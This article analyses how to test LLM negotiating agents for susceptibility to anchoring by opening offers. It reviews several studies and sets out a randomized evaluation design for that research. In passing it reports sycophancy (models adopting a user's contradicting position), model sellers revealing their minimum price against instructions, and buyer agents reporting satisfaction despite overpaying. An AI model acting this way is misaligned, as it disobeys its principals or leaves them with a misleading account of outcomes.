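The average offer across the openings in the test is a better measure of a buyer's toughness than a. Using a can mislead because it is the offer the buyer would make after an opening of zero, which never happens. The soft and susceptible buyer has a lower a than the tough and resistant one, although the soft one offers more after both openings.

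A tester who tried only the $200 opening would see offers of $50, $60, $80 and $90. The tester could rank the buyers by toughness at that price but could not work out their slopes. Similarly, the average shares of the surplus that Liang and Xu measured show how well a model does overall, but not how much the other side's opening offer affected the result.

A slope below b* is also a fault, because the agent is ignoring evidence it should use. Shapira and colleagues found that models that resist weak claims may also resist good ones. In their tests, a user or a source described as trustworthy contradicted a model's answers to factual questions, and the contradiction was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it adopted the trustworthy source's position only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. An agent with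 the same tendency might ignore a genuine service record as well as a bluff about a van.

Finding b* is often the hard part, because the probabilities in an actual purchase aren't given. In a game with known payoffs and probabilities, theory can supply a benchmark. Liang and Xu compared their models with an equilibrium in which each side chooses its best strategy and draws the correct inferences from the other's offers. Negotiators in that equilibrium would have needed 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98.

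Another approach is to check an agent's updates against its own stated beliefs. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) developed it in *BASIL* to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user. They ask the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability these answers imply given the evidence, and compare it with the probability the model states after seeing that evidence.

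In the van example, suppose the agent puts the chance that the engine is sound at 50%. It also estimates that 60% of sellers with sound engines would ask this much, compared with 40% of sellers with faulty ones. The asking price should then raise its estimate of a sound engine to 60%. If the estimate rises to 90% instead, it is 30 points higher than the agent's own assumptions justify. This test only checks whether the agent's estimates are consistent with each other, so an agent that wrongly assumed sellers were honest could follow inflated prices and still pass.

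### Whether resistance is only toughness

One might object that when only price is at stake, resisting a high opening offer is just toughness. A buyer who won't raise his offer when the seller opens at $200 is conceding less, which is what being tough means. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, models toughness as affecting both a negotiator's share and the risk that talks break down, and refusing to follow a high opening offer fits that description.

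The four buyers show that resistance differs from toughness, contrary to the objection. After the $120 opening, the tough and resistant buyer offers $50, while the tough and susceptible one offers $40. A resistant buyer would offer less than a susceptible one after every opening if resistance were just toughness. If the soft and susceptible buyer cut all his offers by $20, to $50 and $70, he would be tougher but no more resistant, because his slope would still be 0.25.

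The difference matters most when the seller can choose how high to open. If the pattern in the table continues, the tough and susceptible buyer offers $80 after an opening of $280 and his full $100 after an opening of $360, while the tough and resistant buyer stays at $50. Backus and Tadelis similarly note that people on eBay often propose the midpoint of the last two offers, and that anyone who expects this would do well to set an extreme starting point.

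The principal can also ask the agent in private what the item is worth. The seller never sees the answer, so the agent has no bargaining reason to state a low or high figure. If the answer still rises with the seller's opening offer, even when that offer carries no information about the item's value, how hard the agent bargains can't explain the rise.

The objection still partly holds in extreme cases. A buyer who offers $1 whatever the seller asks has a slope of zero, and so does one who always offers his full $100. Both count as perfectly resistant, even though they are terrible negotiators. A buyer who is tough enough can therefore stop being susceptible as a side effect, but he will lose most of the deals.

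In the standard economic model of alternating offers, both sides know each other's limits and patience, and the best counteroffer doesn't depend on the opening. The correct slope of counteroffer on opening, b*, is therefore zero. When the limits are private, a high opening may come from a seller who is readier to walk away, so raising the counteroffer may be prudent, but theory gives little guidance on how much. Backus and Tadelis report that eBay bargainers answer larger concessions with larger concessions, a pattern that bargaining models struggle to explain. While b* is in doubt, someone defending an agent with a slope of 0.25 can say that 0.25 was the right response. To refute that defense, the tester has to arrange the negotiation so that the opening carries no information, which fixes b* at zero.

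## Designing a test that isolates the opening offer

Several studies found that higher opening offers went with higher final prices across many negotiations, and concluded from this that language models anchor. But the models in those studies chose their own opening offers, so whatever led a model to open high could also have led it to close high. To isolate the effect of the opening offer, a tester has to choose it at random and keep everything else the same.

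### When the seller's cost drives both prices

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi, Chia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 bargain with itself 100 times over the price of an object. In each game, the seller's production cost was a random number between 20 and 40, and the most the buyer would pay was a random number between 60 and 80. The seller made the first offer. The opening and final prices had a rank correlation of 0.716, where 1 would mean that the games ranked in the same order on both prices. Bianchi and colleagues read this as evidence of a strong anchor.

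The seller's cost could produce the same pattern without any anchoring. Suppose every seller opens at 25 above cost and holds out for 15 above cost, which the buyer always pays. A seller with a cost of 20 opens at 45 and sells at 35. One with a cost of 40 opens at 65 and sells at 55. Opening offers and sale prices are perfectly correlated, but the opening has no effect on the price, because the first seller would still have sold at 35 after opening at 65. The buyer's limit can't produce this correlation, since the seller doesn't know it when making the opening offer.

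Bianchi and colleagues did not adjust for cost, so their 0.716 is compatible with strong anchoring, weak anchoring or none.

### A correction that creates its own correlation

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the experiment with newer models and tried to take the private values into account. They rescaled each price according to where it fell between the two limits:

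rescaled price = (price − seller's cost) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's cost)

Rescaling sets the seller's cost to 0 and the buyer's limit to 1. On this scale, the rank correlation between opening and final price was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in 100 games of self-play. Ríos and colleagues concluded that better reasoning had not removed anchoring.

The rescaling can produce a high correlation by itself, because both rescaled prices are calculated from the same cost and limit. Suppose the seller always opens at 50 and the sale always closes at 45. The seller's cost is either 20 or 40 and the buyer's limit is either 60 or 80, with all four combinations equally common.

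| Seller's cost | Buyer's limit | Rescaled opening | Rescaled final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.417 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.94, although neither price ever changed. If the private values are spread evenly between 20 and 40 and between 60 and 80, as in the experiment, the correlation is about 0.96, which is higher than for either model. The example is fairly realistic, since Ríos and colleagues report that many of the sellers' openings bunched at 50 regardless of the seller's cost.

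Statisticians have known about this problem since 1897, when Karl Pearson showed that dividing two unrelated quantities by the same third quantity makes them correlate. According to *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, the correlation is around 0.5 when all three vary equally in proportion to their averages. *Ratios* (2007) gives the example of counts of storks and babies. The accepted way to allow for the number of women is to add it to the regression, not to divide both counts by it.

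For bargaining, this means regressing the final price on the opening price, the seller's cost and the buyer's limit, all in the original currency. If the opening price is always 50, the regression cannot estimate its effect, which is the correct result because the opening never varies.

Ríos and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Claude's correlation rose from 0.71 at temperature 0 to 0.90 at temperature 1. Claude might anchor more at high temperatures, but here too, a rescaled correlation can change for other reasons, such as a change in how much the prices vary.

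### When the opening reveals what the opener knows

In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Buyers who moved first asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Their opening offers therefore revealed the state of demand, which also determined how many units it made sense to trade. Liang and Xu report these correlations between opening and final terms:

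| Who opened | Term | All negotiations | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Quantity | 0.911 | 0.349 | 0.310 |
| Buyer | Payment | 0.862 | 0.687 | 0.628 |
| Seller | Quantity | 0.164 | 0.435 | 0.269 |
| Seller | Payment | 0.381 | 0.725 | 0.478 |

Most of the 0.911 correlation comes from pooling two groups of buyers, so it is much weaker evidence of anchoring than it appears. High-demand buyers both opened and closed at higher quantities than low-demand buyers. Within each group, the opening quantity was much less strongly correlated with the final one. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that pooling two groups that differ on both variables can produce a correlation that neither group shows.

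Pooling data from the two levels of demand can also hide a relationship. Sellers who moved first didn't know the level of demand and asked for about 60 units on average, which fell between the two levels. The final quantities then rose or fell with the buyer's needs, so the overall correlation of 0.164 is lower than the correlation within either group.

Even the correlations within each group don't isolate the opening offer, because they combine nine models and four settings for how patient each side was. An impatient buyer might offer a large payment at the start and also agree to a large one, which would raise the correlation for payments without any anchoring.

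A fourth study shows how hard it is to rule out every such explanation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models play both sides of a car purchase with ten terms to negotiate. They randomly assigned how much each side cared about each term. In 123 sales of a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. This is more suggestive than a bare correlation, but price accounted for only 17% of what buyers cared about, so both sides may have left it near the first proposal while they argued about the model and the interior.

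Statistical adjustment can only account for causes that researchers have measured, which may not include a seller's confident tone or slow concessions. Setting the opening offer at random removes these alternative explanations. Some experiments have deliberately varied the seller's opening behaviour, including those in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) and *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026).

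### What self-play hides

All four correlational studies relied on self-play for these results. Self-play makes the effect of an opening hard to interpret, even when a tester sets the opening at random, because the final price depends on both sides. Suppose the buyer always counters with $140, and the two then settle halfway between $140 and the seller's second offer. If that second offer rises by 80 cents for each extra dollar in the opening, the final price rises by 40 cents, even though the buyer's counteroffer stays the same. The increase depends partly on what the buyer was willing to accept and partly on how closely the seller stuck to its first number, and the final price alone can't separate the two.

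Testing a model against itself can also hide the effect of opening offers, because the two copies' habits can cancel out. When Gemini 3 Pro bargained with itself, the buyer took a nearly even 54% of the surplus. Against the best OpenAI and Alibaba models, Gemini took 67% as the buyer. Liang and Xu attribute part of the difference to Gemini's aggressive opening offers, which claimed 82–92% of the surplus. A copy of Gemini counters just as aggressively, but the other models countered more softly.

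Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, argue more broadly against testing one language model by having it negotiate with another. The result depends on both the agent's skill and the behaviour of an opponent that nobody fully understands, so a tester can't tell which of them caused a bad price. They replace the opposing model with a simulator. Fixed rules with some random variation determine its prices, when it accepts and when it walks away. A language model then puts these decisions into words but can't change them. Every agent in the benchmark faces the same 1,800 negotiations, with the same limits and random draws.

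A test of anchoring can use much of this design. The steps below apply it to an agent buying the bicycle from the earlier example.

### Fix the private values and tell the agent where the opening comes from

As before, the agent's limit is $200 and the seller's is $120 in every run. The agent's prompt gives the seller's limit only as a range, from $100 to $180.

Random assignment makes the opening offer uninformative, but an agent that doesn't know about it might still reasonably draw conclusions from a high price. The prompt should therefore explain that a computer picks the seller's opening at random, and that neither her limit nor anything she does later depends on it. The opening should then have no effect on the agent's valuation, its counteroffers or what it accepts (a warranted slope of zero).

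An agent might ignore a price it has been told is random but still follow the same price from an ordinary seller. Running the whole test a second time without the explanation would help check for this. The agent's valuation still shouldn't change in that version, but its counteroffers might change for good reasons, so they are harder to judge.

Before the bargaining starts, the tester should ask the agent to state its goal and its limit. In 20% of its games as buyer or seller, Bianchi and colleagues' GPT-3.5 seems to have misread the instructions as requiring it to sell for exactly 40, its production cost. An agent that made this mistake would ignore every opening offer and look perfectly resistant to them.

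The test should also cover a few dozen items at different price levels instead of a single bicycle, with the limits and opening offers in similar proportions. When Bianchi and colleagues multiplied all the sums in their game by the same factor, the object sold for a smaller share of the buyer's money.

### Script the seller

The seller's opening message should be identical in every run except for the price, because wording can also affect the result. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, all 13 language models earned less when the opponent's messages gave honest clues about its bargaining stance than when the messages were neutral, although the clues should have helped them. The message should also not justify the price, for example by mentioning new gears.

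The benchmark's simulator randomises how harsh the opening is, and the tester can restrict it to soft, medium or harsh openings. It sets a seller's opening at a random point, by default roughly 20% to 80% of the way from her limit to the highest price allowed. With a limit of $120 and a maximum of $320, openings range from about $160 to $280. This is a sensible way to test general bargaining skill, but the openings depend on the seller's limit and so reveal some information about it. To test anchoring, the tester should draw the opening from the same list whatever the seller's limit is.

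The test also needs to account for the seller's later offers, which depend on the opening. In the benchmark, each new price moves part of the way from the previous one toward the seller's limit. If she gives up a fifth of the remaining distance each time, her third price is about $222 after an opening of $280 and about $171 after an opening of $200. An agent that always accepted the third price would pay about $51 more after the higher opening, even if the opening had no influence on its judgment.

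Scripting the prices is simpler. Whatever the opening, the seller next asks $210, then $195, then $190, and she accepts any bid that reaches her next scripted price. The drawback is that her first concession is $10 after an opening of $220 and $390 after an opening of $600, and large concessions may change how a buyer behaves. In a human experiment reported in *Determinants of bargaining behavior in a bilateral monopoly situation*, by Druckman, Zechmeister and Solomon, boys at a summer camp bargained with a preprogrammed seller. Her rate of concession affected them more than how defensible her first offer was or the size of her first concession.

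No script can keep both the seller's later prices and the size of the concessions the same across different openings. The main measure should therefore be the agent's first counteroffer, which comes before the seller has conceded anything.

### Choose openings that include extreme ones

Two openings are enough to calculate a slope but not to show whether the response is linear. Five would be better, for example $220, $260, $320, $400 and $600, presented in random order and equally often for each item. All of them are above the agent's limit, so it has no good reason to accept the opening, and almost every run should produce a counteroffer. They are also equally round, so differences in precision can't affect the results.

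A low opening such as $130 is also useful, but the tester should analyse it separately. Many agents will accept it immediately, leaving no counteroffer to measure. Others may counter with a higher price than the seller asked for. When Bianchi and colleagues gave GPT-4 buyers a limit about ten times the seller's cost, 41% of them did this, compared with 11% of ordinary buyers.

### Add runs with an arbitrary number and with no number

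In a second set of runs, the seller names no price and asks the agent to make an offer. Her message still contains a number, the bicycle's listing reference, which takes the same values as the openings, from 220 to 600. In a third set, the message contains no number, and the agent again makes the first offer.

The runs with no number show what the agent would offer unprompted. Suppose its average offer is $140 in those runs, $140 with a reference of 220, and $150 with a reference of 600. The arbitrary number 600 has then raised the offer. If opening offers change the agent's offer but references don't, the agent responds to prices and can ignore other numbers. It may be changing its valuation, or it may have a habit such as splitting the difference, which a reference number wouldn't trigger.

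Comparing these runs with the ones that have an opening offer requires some caution, because a buyer who speaks first is in a different position from one who replies. The slopes within each set are easier to interpret than the difference between the two sets' averages.

### Record more than the final price

Each run should produce a record of four things:

- what the agent says the bicycle is worth to it after hearing the opening
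- its first counteroffer
- whether it accepts when the seller later asks for $195, and again at $190
- how the negotiation ends, including walkouts and runs that reach the maximum number of rounds

Asking an agent for a valuation in the middle of a negotiation may change its next offer, because it has then committed to a number. This is hard to avoid with people, but a tester can copy a model's conversation just after the opening offer, ask one copy for a valuation, and let the other continue bargaining without the question. Bianchi and colleagues' software already saves whole games so that experimenters can reload, change and rerun them.

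The agent should enter each offer in a separate field as well as in its message, because extracting prices from free text causes errors. Liang and Xu found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had given a price per unit instead of the total payment, a mistake that could easily distort an average.

As in experiments on people, the results have to include failed negotiations. Zhang and colleagues log six endings and count a failed negotiation as a gain of zero. In their benchmark, GPT-4o-mini captured 36% of the surplus when it made a deal, but it made one in only 52% of the negotiations where a deal was possible, so its overall share was 19%. The tester should report the failure rate for each opening. If an agent walks out twice as often after $600 as after $220, similar final prices do not show that the opening had no effect.

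A few runs should also have a seller whose minimum price is above the buyer's $200 limit, so that the right outcome is no deal. An agent that buys anyway after a very high opening offer has abandoned its limit.

### Estimate the slope and its uncertainty

The simplest analysis fits a straight line to the first counteroffers. With a warranted slope of zero, the slope of this line is the agent's susceptibility. The tester should look at the averages before trusting the line, however. Suppose the results are these:

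| Opening | $220 | $260 | $320 | $400 | $600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average counteroffer | $140 | $146 | $155 | $158 | $142 |

The counteroffers rise by $18 between the $220 and $400 openings, and the slope over those four points is 0.10. Including the $600 opening lowers the slope to exactly zero, which makes the agent look perfectly resistant. That opening is so far from the others that it has a large influence on the line. The agent followed plausible prices and dismissed an absurd one, so a seller who knew this would open at $400.

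The uncertainty of the slope depends on how much the counteroffers vary and how widely the openings are spread:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(runs per opening × sum of squared distances from the average opening)

The four openings up to $400 average $300, and their squared distances from that average add up to 18,400. If counteroffers after the same opening have a standard deviation of $12, then 50 runs per opening give the slope a standard error of 12 ÷ √(50 × 18,400), or about 0.0125, and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.08 to 0.13. With only five runs per opening, the interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.18, which is enough to detect some susceptibility but too wide to tell whether it is trivial or serious.

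This calculation treats every run as independent evidence, which is reasonable for a claim about one bicycle. For a claim about how the agent buys things in general, the tester should calculate a slope for each item and base the interval on how much those slopes differ. Adding items then helps much more than repeating runs of the same item. At a temperature of zero, repeated runs may be nearly identical, so almost all the useful variation has to come from the items. Zhang and colleagues used that setting and ran each of their 1,800 negotiations once per agent. A company would do better to test at the temperature its agent will use with real sellers.

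Before running the test, the principal should decide how large a slope is tolerable, perhaps 0.05, or five cents for each extra dollar in the opening. With that limit, the agent passes only if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to establish resistance, because a very small test will nearly always produce one.

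## What happens when experimenters change the opening offer

Most experiments on language models that change the opening offer also change something else, such as the seller's instructions, the listed price or which side speaks first. Older models buying without a firm limit paid clearly higher prices when sellers opened higher, though those sellers may also have bargained harder. In an experiment that scripted a full range of openings, a more recent model's counteroffers hardly changed.

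### Telling the seller to anchor

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues at Kyoto University had two copies of the same model bargain over 161 items from Craigslist classified ads. Each item had a description, a target price for the seller and a lower target for the buyer. The models negotiated over each item twice in each condition, for a total of 322 negotiations per condition, each with at most 20 messages.

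In the baseline condition, the seller had a target and instructions to get a high price. In the anchoring condition, its prompt also contained an explanation of the anchoring effect and an instruction to gain an advantage by opening above its target, with no figure specified. In the published dialogues, the anchoring sellers opened 8% to 12% above their target, which is ambitious but not extreme.

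The four models, all 2024 versions, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In further runs, buyers received a warning about the tactic or reasoned at length before replying, and some of these buyers lost less.

Takenami and colleagues scored each deal with two formulas:

buyer utility = (buyer's maximum − price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − buyer's target)

seller utility = (price − seller's minimum) ÷ (seller's target − seller's minimum)

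A party scores 1 if it gets its target price, 0 if it only just reaches its limit, and below 0 if the price is beyond its limit. The agents had no limits, so Takenami and colleagues made them up for the scoring. They placed the seller's minimum 30% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's target, and the buyer's maximum 70% of the way.

These fixed proportions make it possible to convert the average utilities back into prices. In the last two columns below, 0% means the average price equalled the buyer's target, and 100% means it equalled the seller's.

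| Model | Buyer utility, baseline | Buyer utility, anchoring seller | Price position, baseline | Price position, anchoring seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | 73% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | 56% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | 41% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | 69% | 97% |

All four falls in buyer utility are statistically significant. Llama 3 lost the most. Its average price rose from slightly below the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's targets to 85% of the way toward the seller's. GPT-4o lost the least, but it was already paying a high price in the baseline, and an anchoring seller got almost exactly its target price from GPT-4o.

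Items for which the buyer's and seller's target prices were close together weigh heavily in the averages. For a stool, the seller wanted $15 and the buyer $13, so paying one extra dollar lowered the buyer's utility by 0.71. For an apartment with targets $1,020 apart, an extra dollar lowered it by 0.0014. Takenami and colleagues also gave every agent a random personality, such as very timid or a bit sophisticated, and found no significant correlation between the buyer's traits and how much it lost.

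### The apartment, offer by offer

The apartment shows what could lie behind these averages. The seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's $1,530, and GPT-4o played both sides.

| Turn | Baseline | Anchoring seller |
|---|---|---|
| Seller opens | $2,550 | $2,750 |
| Buyer counters | $1,530 | $1,530 |
| Seller's second price | $2,300 | $2,650 |
| Buyer's second offer | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Seller's third price, which the buyer accepts | $2,150 | $2,450 |

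By the formula, the buyer's utility fell by 0.42, from 0.13 to −0.29. That is close to GPT-4o's average drop of 0.38.

The anchoring seller opened $200 higher than the baseline seller, and the final price was $300 higher. If a buyer moves only part of the way toward an anchor, the price should rise by less than the opening did, so something else probably changed too. The anchoring seller conceded less. It came down by $100 and then $200, for a total of $300, while the baseline seller came down by $250 and then $150, for a total of $400. With the baseline concessions, the anchoring seller's third price would have been $2,350, so the smaller concessions account for the other $100 of the increase.

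The buyer's counteroffers were the same in both conversations. In a third dialogue, where the seller opened at $2,850 and the buyer had a warning, GPT-4o again offered $1,530 and then $1,900. The first counteroffer, which is the measure recommended in the previous section, would make this buyer look perfectly resistant to the opening offer.

The opening offer may still have influenced which price the buyer accepted, and the buyer might have refused the same $2,450 from a seller who had opened at $2,550. Alternatively, the buyer might tend to accept the third price it hears, whatever that price is. The two conversations fit both explanations, because the baseline seller never asked for $2,450 on its third turn.

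### A stronger anchor or a tougher seller

The same ambiguity affects the whole experiment, because an instruction to "gain an advantage in the negotiation" could make a seller open higher, concede more slowly and argue more persuasively, and any of these could raise the price. Takenami and colleagues call the drop in buyer utility the buyer's susceptibility, but the drop reflects everything the seller did differently. They also don't report how far the instruction raised the average opening offer, so readers can't calculate how much the price rose for each extra dollar in that offer.

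A third group of sellers, given the same instruction to seek an advantage but told to open at the target price, would have helped. If they had done as well as the anchoring sellers, the high opening offer would not be needed to explain the result.

A second problem is that the prompt gave the buyer a price it would like to pay but let it accept more if the item was really good or came with other perks. Takenami and colleagues included this to keep negotiations from breaking down, but a buyer with a utility of −0.41 had therefore not broken any limit. In the apartment example, the anchoring seller, unlike the baseline seller, offered to look into including utilities and to consider a more flexible lease. The buyer therefore had a reason to pay more that its principal had approved in advance.

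The experiment is good evidence that a short instruction to the seller can cost a model buyer a lot of money when the buyer has no firm limit. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the opening number itself. This matters when choosing a fix, because a buyer that learns to ignore opening offers would gain little if slow concessions caused most of the loss.

Buyers reported being about as satisfied with an anchoring seller as in the baseline. After each negotiation, both agents answered 16 questions about their satisfaction on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o buyers' average rating of their outcome went from 4.96 in the baseline to 5.00 with an anchoring seller, and their rating of the process went from 5.30 to 5.42. Takenami and colleagues read 50 of the GPT-4o cases closely and found that the buyer was more satisfied in 32 of them despite a higher price. Satisfaction also rose slightly for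 Llama 3 and stayed nearly level for GPT-4 and Qwen2.5.

They suggest that the buyer treats the discount from a high opening offer as a success, as people sometimes do. A simpler possibility is that the model gives polite ratings to any friendly conversation that ends in a deal. Either way, a principal who asked the agent how the negotiation went would not learn that the price was inflated.

### Raising the listed price by $30

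Oh, Aghazada and colleagues manipulate the opening offer more directly in AgoraBench, the benchmark they present in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. They set the seller's initial price for the same camera at either $550 or $520. The benchmark always sets this price above the most the buyer is willing to pay, and their worked examples imply a limit of $500 for the camera, so both openings were ambitious but not extreme.

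The buyers were three old versions of Google's Gemini. The table gives the average price they paid in each condition, including a third in which the buyer made the first offer.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens | Price rise per extra dollar in the seller's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 | $0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 | $0.49 |
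| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 | $0.18 |

All three buyers paid more on average after the higher opening offer, but the differences are small, and each average may come from only ten negotiations. If prices in repeated runs had a standard deviation of $20, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about $9. No single difference would then be convincing, although the average of the three, $10.90, would be about twice its own standard error.

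Some of the effect may come from the seller. Sellers in AgoraBench receive a list of each item's cost and selling price, so a seller with $550 on its list may have aimed for a higher price throughout the negotiation than one with $520. As in some studies of people, leaving out failed negotiations may also have exaggerated the effect. In the benchmark's ordinary market, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a deal in 72% of negotiations and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 62%.

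*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same camera prices. The two papers describe the same experiment, so the second does not replicate the first.

### When the buyer opens

Making the first offer helped two of the three Gemini buyers. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $9.50 less than when the seller opened at $520, and Gemini 1.0 Pro paid $20.70 less, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $9.60 more. A buyer gains from opening only if it names a low price, and Gemini 1.5 Flash may have started too high.

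Going first can give a negotiator an advantage even without anchoring. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained with firm limits, and the seller always opened. When neither side knew the other's limit, prices ended up on average 8.7% of the surplus away from an even split, and the seller had no strong advantage. When both sides knew both limits, the seller did better, even though the buyer learned nothing new from the opening offer. Economic theory predicts that the opener can still claim a little more than half of the surplus, because a buyer who rejects the first offer has to wait for a deal, and a later deal is worth less.

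Liang and Xu cite a study by Hasija and Castillo (2025) in which agents did better as buyers than as suppliers through deliberate anchoring. The buyers' advantage may not hold for every model, because in Liang and Xu's own self-play, the side that did better depended on which company had made the model.

In the earliest of these studies, *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024), buyers opened at a fixed multiple of their target price and obtained lower prices, according to Takenami and colleagues. Xia and colleagues also proposed OG-Narrator, a method that uses a formula to set the buyer's offers, starting at 50% of the buyer's budget and rising linearly to 100%. In the camera examples, a buyer with a $500 limit would open at $250, which is extreme given that the seller paid $400.

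Oh and colleagues tested this schedule with six newer models as buyers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, against a DeepSeek model as the seller. In the single-product markets, the buyers made a deal 96% of the time when they chose their own prices and 36% of the time when they followed the schedule. Oh and colleagues report that this seller tended to leave early. An extreme opening can apparently end talks between models, as it can between people, although the schedule's slow concessions may have contributed as much as its first offer.

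The results varied widely between buyers. With the schedule, the deal rate fell to 5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. All the buyers followed the same price formula, so the gap must come from what they wrote or from when they accepted or quit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored higher overall with the schedule than without it, because better prices more than made up for the lost deals. The score combines savings with getting the desired product and counts a failed negotiation as zero.

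### Accepting the first proposal

An agent that asks several sellers for quotes can also favour the first quote it receives. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, assistants bought services for their users from competing businesses. Every model tested favoured the first proposal it received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 100% of the time in some conditions. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 hiring a contractor, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

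The report on the experiment calls this anchoring, but it differs from following a number. The experiment varied which proposal came first, not how high its price was, so no proposal was ambitious or extreme. An agent that accepts the first quote and stops looking may have formed no view of the price. If three proposals are equally good, taking the first is sensible because waiting gains nothing.

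An agent that always takes the first quote overpays when that quote is high. Suppose three contractors ask for $900, $700 and $650, in that order. The agent pays $900, and it would pay $1,000 if the first contractor asked for that. The price it pays rises by a dollar for each dollar added to the first quote, although its estimate of the work's value may not have changed. A tester can distinguish a habit of taking the first quote from a change in that estimate by varying the order of the quotes in some runs and the price of the first quote in others.

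According to *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how agents choose between hotel-style bookings, the bias toward first offers in Microsoft's market made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as quality. PriceBench therefore checks each model for this bias and draws conclusions about its preferences only if it passes. The same check would suit an anchoring test with several sellers, because an agent that always takes the first offer doesn't show how it weighs prices.

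### Extreme openings on a script

Language models don't reliably make extreme opening offers on their own, so experimenters who want to study such offers usually have to supply them. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared the opening positions of people and small OpenAI models in a negotiation where the seller's minimum was $225,000. People opened near $230,000, the middle of the bargaining range, while the model buyers all opened at exactly $225,000. The researchers interpreted this as a failure to assert value, but $225,000 was a good offer for a buyer because it was the lowest price the seller could accept. Choosing it may have required no skill, though, because several of the model sellers revealed their minimum early, against instructions.

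One of Deng and colleagues' sample conversations contains an extreme opening. The seller, whose minimum was $1,000, asked for $2,000 from a buyer whose maximum was $1,100. The buyer rejected this without making a counteroffer. The seller then dropped to $1,500, and the buyer offered $1,000 and later $1,050 before they reached a deal. Unlike the instructions for Takenami and colleagues' buyers, the prompt included several reminders that the limit was absolute. However, with only $100 between the two limits, the opening had little room to affect the price, and there is no matching conversation with a modest opening for comparison.

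*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a far more systematic test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Two players divide 100 points in at most three stages. The first player makes an offer, the second can reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first can reject that and make a final offer. If the final offer is rejected, both get nothing. Each new stage multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4, so delay reduces the value of the points. GPT-5.4 played second and received every possible opening offer from 0 to 100 points, 100 times each, giving its reply and its reasons.

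Theory gives an exact answer here, which comes from working backwards:

- At the third stage, the first player can demand nearly all 100 points, which are then worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.
- At the second stage, the second player therefore has to offer 60 points, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. It keeps 40, which are worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
- At the first stage, the second player should accept anything above 16 points and otherwise counter with 60.

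The opening appears nowhere in the calculation of the counteroffer, so the warranted slope is zero.

When GPT-5.4 rejected the opening offer, it usually countered with 60 points. For the most part, it did not give up more after an insulting offer than after a moderate one. A susceptible agent would have, perhaps conceding 75 points after an opening of 2 and 60 after an opening of 20.

Its acceptances were further from the theory. It accepted offers of 24 points only 30% of the time, 30 points 62% of the time and 38 points 98% of the time. Rejecting 24 points made no financial sense, since its usual counteroffer was worth only 16 points to it. It was too tough when deciding whether to accept, while the opening offer had almost no effect on its counteroffers.

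These are the best data on extreme openings, but they come from a game with a correct answer that a capable model can work out, and asking for reasons may have encouraged it to do so. The model in Bose's tests ignored anchors when it knew the answer but copied them when it had no other information. A buyer of a used van can't calculate the right counteroffer from the rules, so a model that isn't swayed by extreme openings in Fu and colleagues' game could still follow a van seller's opening price.

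### People facing model negotiators

Many agents will bargain with people, and either side can anchor the other. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared 216 people with several kinds of artificial agent in the same bargaining game. The language models accepted offers at high rates, whereas people made strategic concessions and cared about fairness. The experiment did not vary the opening offers, but an agent that accepts readily is at risk from a high one because the other side has less need to lower it.

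In the main part of Fu and colleagues' experiment, 78 participants at the University of Osaka played ten rounds of the three-stage game. A third of them played against each other and the rest against GPT-5.4. People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points against another person and 38.2 against the model. Their bargaining position was the same in both cases, so they seem to have felt less need to be fair to a machine.

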